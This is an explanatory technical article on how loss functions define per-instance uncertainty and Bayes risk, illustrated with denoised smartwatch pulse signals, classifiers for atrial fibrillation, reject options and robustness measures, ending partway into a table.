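# Decision cost and Bayes risk for single model outputs when no downstream classifier is used

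## The problem: how far to trust one output

Uncertainty quantification is the study of how far to trust a machine-learning model's output. In its decision-theoretic form, an output is trustworthy when the expected loss from acting on it is low. A model that removes noise from a smartwatch's pulse signal is a good first example because its user usually can't check the result.

The watch traces the pulse by photoplethysmography (PPG). It shines light into the skin and records how much comes back, which varies with blood flow. PPG can reveal atrial fibrillation, a disorganised heart rhythm that often goes unnoticed and raises the risk of stroke. Torres-Soto and Ashley (2020), in *Multi-task deep learning for cardiac rhythm detection in wearable devices*, built a detector for it and described noise in wrist-worn devices as an unsolved problem. Noise arises when the arm moves, the sensor slips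 or its contact with the skin changes. According to Kwon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *MURFormer*, the resulting artefacts can shift the signal's peaks, change the shape of a pulse and make successive pulses less consistent, which can make an irregular rhythm harder to detect.

Software can remove much of this noise. Kwon and colleagues recorded 24 people who wore a watch-type device on each wrist and kept one hand still while the other moved as they wrote, typed or walked. They trained a model to turn the noisy signal into the clean one, and on these recordings it cut the average error in heart rate by 66 per cent. The model also estimates how far each quarter-second of its first attempt probably is from the clean signal, then reworks the doubtful stretches. These estimates score parts of a single output, but a distance between two signals still has to be converted into a decision cost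 for the wearer.

### Clean and wrong

Many other denoisers are generative models, which learn from examples what a kind of signal, image or text looks like and produce new ones. Given a noisy recording, a generative model fills in what the noise has hidden with whatever its training examples make likely.

An output can describe what is likely in general and still be false for a particular wearer. In *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025), Granstedt, Kc and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration define a hallucination as an error that looks plausible, and they separate impactful hallucinations, which harm the task at hand, from benign ones. In one of their examples, an AI model sharpened a CT scan made from reduced data and added two loops of bowel and some plaque-like features. A reader needs the reference image alongside to recognise all of these as false. They also stress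 that no later processing can recover a diagnostic detail that the device never measured.

Errors of omission are just as hard to see. The review *Generative Modeling for Physiological Signals* (Bao, Kamavuako and Chatterjee, 2026) gives the example of a heart-sound denoiser that suppresses a murmur together with the noise, which makes the waveform cleaner but less useful to the doctor. It concludes that a low reconstruction error is not enough if the model has removed the events that matter.

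A model's output can look right and score well on a standard measure while containing almost nothing about the individual. The clearest example comes from work on pulse signals from face cameras. In *Template Collapse and Information-Theoretic Limits in Camera rPPG Pulse Morphology Restoration*, Ben Ahmed (2026) tested 16 model designs on restoring the shape of a person's pulse. A trivial predictor that returned the same average pulse for everyone reached a correlation of 0.77 with the true pulses. One trained model reached 0.90, but it drew almost the same pulse for everyone. Its outputs for different people correlated at 0.996 with each other, while real pulses correlate at about 0.60. This result does not show that watch denoisers fail in the same way, because a camera picks up much less than a sensor on the skin, and Ben Ahmed expects wrist sensors to keep information about pulse shape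 that cameras lose.

The risk also differs between recordings. In *Vib2ECG* (2026), a model that reconstructs heart traces from chest vibrations hallucinated much less often when the timing of the heartbeats was clear in the input. The model's average quality score is therefore a poor guide to the trace on the screen, and the wearer needs a score for that trace.

### Actions, outcomes and losses

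An *instance* is one input together with the model's output for it, here a noisy recording and its cleaned trace. *Decision making under uncertainty* (Gutmann, 2025), a lecture course at Edinburgh, describes the choice of what to do next as a game. A person first takes an *action* a. Then a hidden fact, the *outcome* z (or y where it is a class label), is revealed. The person incurs a *loss* ℓ(a, z), a number for how bad that action is given that outcome.

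Suppose the wearer can either use the cleaned trace or discard it and record again. The trace is misleading if an invented or missing feature would change what a reader concludes from it, and faithful otherwise. A trace with only benign hallucinations is therefore faithful. The losses below are made-up numbers, where 1 is the inconvenience of one repeat recording.

| Action | The trace is faithful | The trace is misleading |
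|---|---|---|
| Use the trace | 0 | 10 |
| Discard it and record again | 1 | 1 |

The 10 combines two harms, false reassurance and false alarms. Both appear in the ethics statement of *BeatFlow-ECG* (2026), which presents a model for reconstructing heart traces from wearable signals. A more detailed table would give each harm its own column, since a missed arrhythmia and an unnecessary trip to the doctor are rarely equally harmful.

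The wearer does not know the outcome, so they must rely on a *belief*, the probability distribution over outcomes that the model supplies for this instance. The *conditional risk* of an action is its expected loss under that belief, which is the sum, over all outcomes, of the loss under each outcome times its probability.

R(a) = Σ p(z) ℓ(a, z), summed over the outcomes z

Suppose that, under the belief, the trace has a 0.04 probability of being misleading. Using it has a conditional risk of 0.96 × 0 + 0.04 × 10 = 0.4, and discarding it has a conditional risk of 1 whatever the belief, so using it is better. The *per-instance Bayes risk* is the lowest conditional risk that any available action achieves on the instance, which here is 0.4. If the probability for a second recording is 0.30, using that trace has a conditional risk of 3. The wearer should then discard it and record again, and the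 per-instance Bayes risk is 1. The two actions have equal conditional risk at a probability of 0.10.

For a third trace with a probability of 0.90, the per-instance Bayes risk is again 1, because recording again is still an option with a loss of 1. But the conditional risk of *using* the trace is 9, up from 3 for the second trace. Either quantity is enough to decide between using and discarding a trace, but only the conditional risk of using it ranks the second trace as more reliable than the third. A *trustworthiness indicator* is a score for a single instance that should be worse when the expected loss is higher, so anyone reporting one has to state which action's loss it tracks.

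Different costs can also change the decision even if the model stays the same. A jogger who only wants a rough heart rate might put the loss from a misleading trace at 2. The conditional risk of using the second trace is then 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, which is less than 1, so the jogger should use it.

Losses can also be measured in meaningful units. Gutmann works through the case of a 70-year-old man who may have mild cognitive impairment and can either take up training sessions and a healthier way of life or do nothing. The losses are in quality-adjusted life years, where one unit is a year in perfect health. Before any test, the probability of impairment is one in nine, and doing nothing has the lower expected loss, about 0.004 against 0.005. An online test raises the probability to two in three, and taking action then has the lower expected loss, about 0.021 against 0.025. These results depend on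 assumed inputs, including that a year of unmanaged impairment is equivalent to losing 14 days.

### Two meanings of "Bayes risk"

Textbooks often use "Bayes risk" to mean the lowest expected loss *averaged over all instances*. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) uses the term this way and calls the value for a single observation the "point-wise or conditional Bayes risk". If four fifths of a wearer's recordings resemble the first one above and one fifth resemble the second, the averaged Bayes risk is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52, although the value is 0.4 for the first kind of recording and 1 for the second. From here on, "per-instance Bayes risk" means the value for one instance.

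Textbooks also tend to compute the quantity from the true probabilities, whereas the figures above use the model's own probabilities, which may be wrong.

### Belief, error and variability

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.04 to each of 1,000 traces, and the wearers use them all. Someone then obtains clean reference recordings and finds that 200 of the traces were misleading. Three different numbers describe this group:

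- The model's beliefs imply a loss of 0.4 per trace. This is the spread of its beliefs, put in terms of loss: how unsure the model is by its own lights.
- The wearers in fact lost 200 × 10 / 1,000 = 2 per trace. This reflects the model's actual error rate.
- A person who knew that one trace in five was misleading, but could not tell which, would have discarded them all and lost 1 per trace. That loss comes from the variability of the data. Traces that look alike to the model turn out differently, and better beliefs about the overall rate do not remove the mixture.

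Researchers have used the word "uncertainty" for all three quantities. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) traces much confusion in the field to this habit and connects the quantities with a formula. The expected loss from acting on the model's beliefs, minus the loss that the variability of the data makes unavoidable, equals the excess loss due to wrong beliefs. In the example, that is 2 − 1 = 1 per trace. The model's own figure of 0.4 does not enter the calculation. Because a model can be very confident even when it is badly wrong, Bickford Smith and colleagues insist on *external grounding*, which means checking the model against something outside it, here the losses that people actually incur.

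Pignet, Regniez and Klein (2025), in *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring*, treat uncertainty quantification as estimating how trustworthy a single prediction is. For a classifier, a natural target is the true probability that its label for a given input is wrong. Nobody can observe that probability. A test example shows only whether that one label was right, so any test of an uncertainty indicator has to compare many instances.

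### Classifiers, precision, recall and F1

A loss is easier to name when the cleaned signal goes to a downstream classifier, a separate model with the narrow task of assigning the signal a label, such as "atrial fibrillation" or "no atrial fibrillation". If an electrocardiogram from the same minutes supplies the correct label, we can count the classifier's mistakes.

*Trustworthy deep domain adaptation for wearable photoplethysmography signal analysis* (Bench, 2026) applies this approach to denoised pulse signals. It assigns a cost of 1 to a wrong label and 0 to a right one, so the conditional risk of choosing a label is the probability that it is wrong, and the per-instance Bayes risk is one minus the probability of the most likely label.

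Counting mistakes over a whole set of recordings gives the usual measures of a classifier's performance. Take 1,000 recordings, of which 50 contain atrial fibrillation, and a classifier that flags 60. Of those 60, 40 do contain it (*true positives*, TP) and 20 do not (*false positives*, FP). The classifier misses 10 cases (*false negatives*, FN) and rightly leaves 930 recordings alone (*true negatives*, TN). *Precision* is the share of flagged recordings that deserve the flag, TP / (TP + FP) = 40/60, or 0.67. *Recall*, also called sensitivity, is the share of real cases that the classifier finds, TP / (TP + FN) = 40/50, or 0.80. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two:

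F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 80 / 110 ≈ 0.73

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, lies nearer to the smaller of the two, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything, which would give perfect recall but very poor precision. F1 also leaves out true negatives, which makes it useful for rare conditions. A program that never flags anyone would label 95 per cent of these recordings correctly but find no one who is ill, and its F1 would be 0. Torres-Soto and Ashley chose F1 over accuracy for this reason. Their full model reached an F1 of 0.96 on held-out recordings, against 0.54 for a version trained only on the rhythm labels. The 0.96 describes the whole test set, but the full model also gives each recording a quality score, so that users can set aside rhythm labels that rest on poor signals.

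### What remains open

Bench ends with two difficulties, each of which raises a question. One concerns outputs that don't go to a classifier. With a classifier, the outcome is the true label, the actions are the labels it can assign, and each mistake can count as 1. When a wearer or a doctor looks at the trace directly, none of this is already defined. For the table above, someone had to decide what "misleading" means, which actions are available, and why the worst cell is 10 rather than 3. The question is what the loss is without a classifier, and who can set it.

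The other question is whether every performance measure can be written as a loss on a single instance. The error rate can, because it is the average of a loss that is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. Bench identifies F1 as a harder case because it depends on the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives across all predictions.

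## Theory: how a loss function determines a measure of uncertainty

Researchers have proposed many scores for how uncertain a model is about a single instance, including variance, entropy and one minus the probability of the most likely class. In decision theory, each of these is the lowest expected loss that any action can achieve, and they differ because they are based on different loss functions.

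### The central result

Start with a belief p and a loss ℓ(a, z). First find the action a* with the lowest expected loss under that belief:

a* = argmin over a of E_p[ℓ(a, z)]

Here E_p stands for the expected value under p. The uncertainty of the belief is the expected loss of this best action:

h[p] = E_p[ℓ(a*, z)]

The quantity h[p] is the Bayes risk for a single instance, computed from the model's predicted probabilities. For the pulse trace with a 0.04 probability of being misleading, h[p] was 0.4.

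The statistician Morris DeGroot set out this idea in 1962 and Philip Dawid developed it in 1998, according to Bickford Smith and colleagues' *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, which was presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. The paper concludes that the choice between uncertainty measures isn't arbitrary once someone has specified a loss, because the loss determines the measure. Two people with different decisions to make may therefore need different measures for the same belief.

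Conversely, DeGroot remarked in a later paper, *Changes in Utility as Information*, that every suitably regular convex function of beliefs is the value of some decision problem. He worked with utility, which is loss with the sign reversed, so in terms of loss, almost any sensible concave score is h[p] for some ℓ. Anyone who reports entropy out of habit has therefore adopted a loss function, which they may not endorse.

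h[p] is concave because the expected loss of any fixed action is linear in the probabilities, and h[p] is the smallest of these expected losses. As a result, a person who updates their beliefs by the rules of probability can't expect new information to raise h[p] on average, though a particular observation can raise it. If the wearer learns that their arm was moving, and the probability of a misleading trace rises from 0.04 to 0.30, h[p] goes up from 0.4 to 1. DeGroot accepted this consequence and noted that the information in a single observation may be negative.

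### Three standard losses

Suppose a watch has to report a heart rate, and its model assigns a probability of 0.8 to 60 beats per minute and 0.2 to 90.

**Squared error.** The action is a number a, and the loss is (a − z)². Write μ for the mean of the belief and expand the loss around it:

(a − z)² = (a − μ)² + 2(a − μ)(μ − z) + (μ − z)²

Averaging over z removes the middle term, because μ − z averages to zero, and leaves (a − μ)² plus the variance of the belief. Only the first part depends on the action, and it is zero when a = μ. Under squared error, the best action is therefore the mean, and h[p] is the variance. In the example, the watch should report 66, even though the model gives that value zero probability, and h[p] = 0.8 × 6² + 0.2 × 24² = 144.

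**Log loss.** The action is now a whole probability distribution a over the outcomes, and the loss is −ln a(z), which is large if the report gave a low probability to what then happened. The expected loss is −Σ p(z) ln a(z). Subtract from it the entropy of the belief, H(p) = −Σ p(z) ln p(z), and the difference is

Σ p(z) ln [p(z) / a(z)]

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative, and it is zero only when a = p. (The proof uses the inequality ln x ≤ x − 1.) So the best action is to report the belief itself, and h[p] is the entropy. For the watch, the entropy is about 0.50, whereas reporting even odds would have an expected loss of 0.69.

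Statisticians had long known that, among a set of possible distributions, the one with the highest entropy also minimises the worst-case expected log loss. Grünwald and Dawid (2004) extended this result to arbitrary decision problems and loss functions in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*.

Under **0–1 loss**, the action is to name one outcome k, and the loss is 0 if k is right and 1 if it is wrong. Naming k has an expected loss of 1 − p(k), which is lowest for the most likely outcome, so h[p] = 1 − max p. For the watch, h[p] is 0.2. Bickford Smith and colleagues derive only the variance and entropy cases. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) gives the 0–1 formula, and Bench used it for denoised pulse signals.

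The three results, 144, 0.50 and 0.2, all describe one belief in different units. The choice of measure can also change which instance looks more uncertain. Suppose a classifier has three labels: normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation and some other irregular rhythm. Its probabilities are 0.50, 0.50 and 0 for one recording, and 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225 for another. The first recording is more uncertain under the 0–1 measure, with 0.50 against 0.45 for the second. Entropy reverses the order, with 0.69 and 1.00, because it also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. That spread matters to someone who wants the full list of probabilities, but not to someone who will act only on the top label. With two labels, the measures always agree on the order, as Hofman and colleagues point out.

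### Labels with equal and unequal costs

Misclassification loss is easy to define because the task supplies the actions (the labels), the outcome (the true label) and a simple loss of 0 or 1. Even for labels, though, treating all mistakes as equally bad is an assumption. Two users of the same classifier may assign different losses. A researcher who wants a dataset with as few wrong labels as possible assigns a loss of 1 to every mistake. A screening clinic assigns a loss of 1 to a false alarm but 10 to a missed case of atrial fibrillation. If the probability of fibrillation is p, the clinic's expected loss is 10p for labelling the recording "no fibrillation" and 1 − p for labelling it "fibrillation". The clinic's uncertainty is the smaller of these two values, and the researcher's is the smaller of p and 1 − p.

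| Probability of fibrillation | Researcher's best label | Researcher's h[p] | Clinic's best label | Clinic's h[p] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | No fibrillation | 0.05 | No fibrillation | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | No fibrillation | 0.20 | Fibrillation | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | Fibrillation | 0.40 | Fibrillation | 0.40 |

The recording with a probability of 0.60 is the most uncertain of the three for the researcher and the least uncertain for the clinic. The researcher's uncertainty peaks at a probability of 1/2, but the clinic's peaks at 1/11, where its two labels have equal expected costs. A single confidence figure sent to both users would rank the recordings wrongly for one of them.

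A loss table should also leave out harm that no available action can change. If the clinic added 5 to both losses for patients with fibrillation, because the illness is bad whatever the label, its best labels would stay the same but h[p] would rise by 5p. Recordings from people who are probably ill would then look less trustworthy, even though their labels were just as reliable as before.

### The output that the user receives

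The measure h[p] is the conditional risk of the best action. A user needs the conditional risk of the output the system actually produced. This risk is at least h[p], and it equals h[p] only if the system chose a best action for that user's loss.

Suppose the watch shows the likeliest heart rate, 60, to a user whose loss is squared error. The conditional risk is 0.2 × 30² = 180, while the lowest achievable risk is 144. The gap of 36 is the squared distance between the 60 on the display and the best report, 66. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, give the general form of this calculation:

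R(a) = B(a*, a) + h[p]

The term B is a Bregman divergence, a measure of how far the delivered action lies from the best one. For squared error it is the squared distance, and for log loss it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The formula assumes a *strictly proper* loss, which means that only reporting the true belief minimizes the expected loss. The 0–1 loss doesn't meet this condition, but subtraction shows that the expected loss of delivering label k exceeds that of the best label by max p − p(k).

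Unequal costs create a similar gap. For the recording with a 0.20 probability of fibrillation, a classifier built to minimise the error rate outputs "no fibrillation". For the clinic, that label has a conditional risk of 10 × 0.20 = 2, compared with 0.80 for the best label. An indicator that reported 0.80 alongside the delivered label would understate the clinic's expected loss by more than half.

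The difference matters most for systems that sample their output from their belief, as many generative models do. Suppose such a system reports a heart rate and the user's loss is 0–1. With probability 0.8 it reports 60, which has a 0.2 probability of being wrong. Otherwise it reports 90, which has a 0.8 probability of being wrong. The value of h[p] is 0.2 in both cases, so it understates the risk for a user who receives the 90. Averaged over the random draw, the probability of error is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is correct for the system as a whole but not for either output. This average equals one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, known as the Gini impurity, which is also h[p] for a squared-error loss on the reported probabilities.

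### When the belief is wrong

All the figures so far take the model's belief at face value. A related account starts instead from the true probabilities of the labels for inputs like this one. Kotelevskii and Panov (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, define the *pointwise risk* of a prediction as its expected loss under those true probabilities, and split it in two:

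pointwise risk = Bayes risk + excess risk

The losses from the 1,000 pulse traces split the same way: 1 per trace was unavoidable and 1 per trace came from wrong beliefs. Researchers often call the Bayes risk *aleatoric* uncertainty and the excess risk, which comes from a lack of knowledge, *epistemic* uncertainty.

Suppose that 40 per cent of recordings with certain features contain atrial fibrillation, and that all mistakes cost 1. The best label is "no fibrillation", so the Bayes risk is 0.40. A classifier that puts the probability of fibrillation at 0.55 chooses the wrong label and has a pointwise risk of 0.60, which includes an excess risk of 0.20. A second classifier that puts the probability at 0.10 chooses the best label, so its excess risk is zero, but the risk estimated from its output, h[p] = 0.10, is a quarter of its true risk of 0.40.

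The second classifier makes the best possible decisions but gives its users a badly misleading indicator. This can happen because 0–1 loss depends only on which label has the highest predicted probability. Under log loss, the same classifier would have an excess loss of 0.31 for its wrong probability. Hofman and colleagues correctly classify 0–1 loss as proper but not strictly proper, because reporting the true probabilities minimises the expected loss, but so do many other reports. Kotelevskii and Panov mistakenly list it among the strictly proper scoring rules.

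Nobody knows the true probabilities, so both groups estimate the split from several plausible models. Imagine three classifiers, trained on different samples of the data, which put the probability of fibrillation at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. The average is 0.4, and the combined prediction is "no fibrillation". Now treat each classifier in turn as if it were right:

- The combined prediction would be wrong with probability 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8, an average of 0.40. This is the estimate of the total risk.
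- Someone who knew which classifier was right would choose the best label each time and be wrong with probability 0.1, 0.3 or 0.2, an average of 0.20. This estimates the Bayes risk.
- The difference, 0.20, estimates the excess risk. All of it comes from the third classifier, the only one that favours the other label.

The total of 0.40 is the relevant number for deciding whether to rely on this label. The split helps in deciding whether to collect more data.

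The uncertainty estimate also depends on how one fills in the unknown truth. Kotelevskii and Panov describe several ways to do this, including one that uses the averaged belief as both the prediction and the truth, which makes the excess risk zero by construction. They also acknowledge a deeper problem with unfamiliar inputs. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs will assign probabilities to a picture of a pigeon, but the "true" probability that the pigeon is a dog has no clear meaning. And if all the models make the same mistake, their agreement will hide it, so the estimates still need to be checked against evidence from outside the models.

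### Matching the measure to the task

If the loss determines the measure, the best measure should change with the task. Hofman and colleagues tested this. They distinguish the *task loss*, used to judge the final result, from the *uncertainty loss*, used to build the measure.

For selective prediction, where a model may withhold its least certain outputs, they prove that it is best to rank outputs by the expected loss of the prediction actually made. This supports using the conditional risk of the delivered output. When the model delivers its averaged belief, the estimate of that risk is the total uncertainty under the task loss. They conclude that the common practice of judging aleatoric and epistemic measures by how well they identify outputs to withhold is questionable, since neither is designed for that purpose. However, the proof concerns the true expected loss, which a model can only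 estimate.

An experiment with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, agreed with the theory. On CoverType, a dataset of forest types, the matching uncertainty loss gave the best results for each of three task losses. The advantage was clearest for 0–1 loss, the usual choice in practice.

Other tasks favoured other measures. To test whether epistemic uncertainty could reveal unfamiliar images, Hofman and colleagues trained models on the photographs in CIFAR-10, then mixed in images from other collections. With an ensemble, the log-loss measure scored 0.860 at separating CIFAR-10 from the similar CIFAR-100, and the 0–1 measure scored 0.762, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In active learning, where a model chooses which examples people should label next, the 0–1 measure did better than the others. They suggest this is because it ignores disagreements between models that would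 not change the label, so it picks examples whose labels are in doubt. Neither task has an obvious loss on a single prediction, and the evidence for the choice of measure is purely empirical for both.

Alamri and colleagues use the same kind of decomposition to explain why the literature contains so many measures. They take the action that would be best under the true probabilities and compute its expected loss under the model's belief. This tests how realistic the belief is, since under log loss it heavily penalises a model that expects things which almost never happen. A user who acts on the model's output has a different expected loss, because they take the action that is best under the model's belief while outcomes follow the true probabilities.

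For a collection of models, this expected loss splits into three terms: the bias (the distance between the average belief and the truth), the variance (the disagreement among the models), and the average of the models' h[p] values. With squared error and the three classifiers above, the variance is 0.087 and the average h[p] is 0.153. We can compute both from the models alone, but not the bias, which depends on the true probability of fibrillation. The bias is 0 if that probability is 0.4 and 0.09 if it is 0.7.

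In their analysis, whether uncertainty counts as "epistemic" depends partly on what one plans to deploy. If a hospital will install one of the three classifiers and doesn't yet know which, the 0.087 is uncertainty about that choice. If it will install the average of the three as a single system, the 0.087 becomes part of that system's h[p], which is 0.087 + 0.153 = 0.24. The total is the same in both cases.

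### Robustness as a rival

An uncertainty measure derived from a loss can be no more accurate than the belief it is computed from. *Robustness quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) proposes measuring how far one could alter the model before its prediction for a given instance changed, instead of estimating uncertainty. A prediction that stays the same under large alterations would also stay the same under large errors in training, whether or not the actual errors are large.

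They apply this to *generative classifiers*, which model the joint probability of a label and a set of input features. In the simplest version, someone replaces a fraction ε of the model's distribution with an arbitrary other distribution. The most damaging replacement puts all its weight on the runner-up label together with the observed features. Write Δ for the difference between the joint probabilities of the top label and the runner-up. The runner-up draws level when ε = (1 − ε)Δ, so the robustness of the prediction is

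ε = Δ / (1 + Δ)

Δ can differ sharply from 1 − max p. Suppose a classifier gives the top label a probability of 0.8 and the runner-up 0.2 for each of two recordings, but assigns a probability of 0.1 to the features of one recording and 0.001 to those of the other. The 0–1 uncertainty is 0.2 for both, while Δ is 0.06 for the common recording and 0.0006 for the rare one. The rare recording's label is therefore about a hundred times less robust, because it depends on a part of the distribution about which the model probably learned very little.

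Detavernier and De Bock first used artificial data so that they could control the size of the training set and how much it differed from the test data. When the training set was small or very different from the test data, the uncertainty measures became worse at identifying wrong predictions, while robustness continued to work well. In a follow-up on 14 real datasets, *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), they found that robustness could also outperform uncertainty measures, and that combining the two could do better still.

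*Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) has the most detailed comparison, covering 11 datasets. For each indicator, they discarded the least trustworthy predictions and measured the accuracy of the rest. With generative forests, a probabilistic relative of random forests, 1 − max p did badly. Accuracy was about 84 per cent after discarding 10 per cent of the predictions but only about 81 per cent after discarding 90 per cent, so the predictions the model was most sure of were less accurate than average. With 90 per cent discarded, the best robustness measure reached 90.5 per cent, and an epistemic measure that requires retraining the model on several samples of the data reached 91.7 per cent. With naive Bayes classifiers, which are simpler, all the indicators performed about equally well across all discard rates.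 Detavernier and De Bock decline to name a best measure, but they note that the robustness measures need no retraining.

The result for generative forests is an objection to relying on h[p] alone. When costs are equal and the belief is correct, 1 − max p is the probability of error, and no other indicator could improve on it. Its failure therefore suggests that these models' beliefs are incorrect, and robustness has an advantage wherever beliefs are incorrect in this way.

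However, robustness still depends partly on a loss function. The formula contains no costs, but it is applied to the most likely label, which is the best action only under 0–1 loss. For the recording with a 0.20 probability of fibrillation, the researcher's best label is "no fibrillation", and it would change if the probability rose above one half. The clinic's best label is "fibrillation", and it would change if the probability fell below one in eleven, so how much alteration a decision can withstand depends on the costs. Robustness also isn't measured in units of loss, so a wearer can't weigh it against the inconvenience of recording again. The method also needs predictions that are distinct labels. A cleaned pulse trace changes slightly with almost any alteration to the model, so someone would first have to decide which changes matter.

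## Theory: what must be specified when there is no classifier

Without a classifier, someone has to supply a checkable outcome, a list of actions and a unit of cost. Bench recommends building the cost from the user's preferences, then checking it against what users actually lose.

### What the classifier supplied

An electrocardiogram can confirm a label, but confirming that a cleaned pulse trace is faithful requires a clean recording of the same heartbeats, which a watch that needs a denoiser doesn't have. In *Some Thoughts About the Design of Loss Functions*, Hennig and Kutlukaya (2007) contrast prediction, where the truth becomes observable later, with estimation, where it generally doesn't. They add that even a prediction may never be compared with the true value, because people react early when the prediction is unfavorable. Similarly, a wearer who discards a trace usually doesn't find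 out whether it was misleading.

A trace on a screen also comes with no list of possible actions. The wearer might use it, record again or send it to a doctor, and a trace good enough for one of these purposes may be useless for another. *U-Trustworthy Models* (Vashistha and Farahi, 2024) takes the phrase "B is trustworthy to do X" from the philosophy of trust, with B as a model and X as a set of decisions. On this view, calling an output trustworthy without naming X is an incomplete claim.

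The unit of loss is also missing. Berger (1985), in *Utility and Loss*, points out that consequences may have no obvious scale of measurement. He describes an exclusive company that is considering selling its product in discount stores. The company can estimate the extra profit fairly easily, but not the long-term damage to its prestige. False reassurance and a wasted minute are just as hard to compare. Multiplying every loss by ten would change no decision, so the user only has to specify how bad each harm is relative to the others.

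### Withholding at a fixed cost

The simplest construction settles the list of actions. The system either delivers its output or withholds it, and withholding costs a fixed amount ε whatever the outcome. Chow worked out the best rule in 1957 and 1970. If r is the conditional risk of the output, the rule is

deliver if r < ε, withhold if r > ε

and the expected loss of the better action is the smaller of r and ε. The choice between using a pulse trace and recording again was an example of this, with r = 10p and ε = 1, where p is the probability that the trace is misleading.

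The rule needs ε to be in the same units as the loss from errors. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, note that this is difficult when the two costs have different physical units. For example, a hospital might measure errors by harm to patients and withheld outputs by staff hours. It could then set a limit instead of a cost. It could cap the average loss on delivered outputs and withhold as few as possible, or fix the share of outputs to deliver and minimize their average loss. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends limiting the share withheld when the bottleneck is how fast someone can process those cases.

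Franc and colleagues prove that both options lead back to Chow's rule, with a different way of setting the threshold. Suppose that four equally common kinds of trace have conditional risks of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and that a clinic wants an average loss of at most 0.1 on the traces it delivers. It can deliver the first three kinds, whose average risk is 0.1. This choice implies a cost for withholding between 0.2 and 0.5, although the clinic never stated one. A patient who receives the third kind bears a risk of 0.2, twice the promised average.

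A fixed ε is wrong when the loss from withholding depends on the outcome. A healthy wearer who sees a blank screen loses a minute, but someone with atrial fibrillation may miss a diagnosis. Withholding then needs its own row in the loss table, with a different entry for each outcome. A larger problem is that Chow's rule takes the loss from a bad output as given. For a classifier, this is the loss from a wrong label, but for a trace it still has to be defined.

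### Distance from a correct output

One way to fill this gap is to imagine the correct output and measure how far the delivered one is from it. Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, do this for text, with a measure of similarity between answers, but the same formula works for signals. Let the outcome z be the correct trace and let d(a, z) be the distance between it and the delivered trace a. Then

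R(a) = E_p[d(a, z)]

and the per-instance Bayes risk is the smallest value of R(a) among the candidate traces. The expectation runs over traces that the model itself generates, so nobody needs the real one.

Suppose the model considers three traces equally likely. The distance is 1 between the first and second, 4 between the first and third, and 5 between the second and third. Delivering the first trace is the best choice because its conditional risk is (0 + 1 + 4) / 3 ≈ 1.7, compared with 2 for the second and 3 for the third.

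The construction assumes that the model's distribution over correct outputs is trustworthy. Wang and Holmes acknowledge that their measure may do no better than rules of thumb if the model is badly miscalibrated. For example, if a denoiser adds the same false heartbeat to every trace it generates, the traces will be close together and the delivered one will look safe.

It also assumes that the distance reflects what the user cares about. In a trace of 30 similar beats, a denoiser that makes every beat 30 per cent too tall produces a squared error of 9 per cent of the signal's energy (the sum of its squared values). A denoiser that replaces one beat with a flat line produces a squared error of only about 3 per cent. The first trace is therefore about three times worse by squared distance, although its heart rate and rhythm are intact and the second trace has a gap that could be mistaken for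 an irregular rhythm.

### Loss on a quantity taken from the output

Many users need only one feature of an output. Write g(z) for that feature, such as the heart rate in a pulse trace, and define the loss on it:

R(a) = E_p[ℓ(a, g(z))]

With a generative model, we can estimate the expected loss by drawing many samples, measuring the feature in each one and averaging the losses. Basing the loss on a feature can also give us an outcome we can check again. For example, an electrocardiogram can't show what the clean pulse trace looked like, but it does give the heart rate.

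Raeth and Ludwig (2026), in *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models*, apply the idea to an offshore wind farm whose operator must promise an amount of power hours in advance. The forecast is of wind speed, but the cost depends on power. At very high wind speeds the turbines shut down for safety, and production drops from its peak to zero. Failing to foresee a shutdown brings the largest penalty, so a small error in wind speed matters far more near the shutdown point than elsewhere.

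Now take a watch that denoises a pulse signal and displays a heart rate. Suppose that showing a value with an error above 5 beats per minute costs 10, showing a more accurate value costs nothing, and withholding the value costs 1. Let q be the probability, under the model's belief, of an error above 5. Then

R(show) = 10q and R(withhold) = 1

so the watch should show the value only if q is below 0.1. To estimate q, it could generate 200 clean traces from the noisy recording and count how many have a heart rate more than 5 beats from the displayed value. If 12 of them do, q is 0.06, showing the value has a conditional risk of 0.6, and the watch should show it. If 30 do, q is 0.15 and the risk is 1.5, so the watch should leave the display blank.

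The loss also determines which number to show. For the belief that puts probability 0.8 on 60 beats and 0.2 on 90, squared error favoured showing 66. That value is wrong by either 6 or 24 beats, so it always incurs a loss of 10 under the new loss function. Showing 60 has a conditional risk of 2, and withholding the number has the lowest risk, at 1.

This construction ignores everything else in the output. A person with atrial fibrillation can have a normal average heart rate, so the display may be correct even though the trace doesn't show the arrhythmia. Raeth and Ludwig tested this kind of loss on artificial data whose outcomes formed two clusters, one of them costly. A generative model trained with a general accuracy score gave the costly cluster too little probability. Training on the decision cost alone led to good actions but badly distorted the predicted distribution. They therefore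 recommend training on a combination of the score and the cost.

### How the loss can reverse a ranking

Suppose the watch produces two readings. Reading A is off by 20 beats with probability 0.05, reading B is off by 6 beats with probability 0.5, and each is otherwise exactly right. The watch can show a reading as it is or withhold it.

| | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
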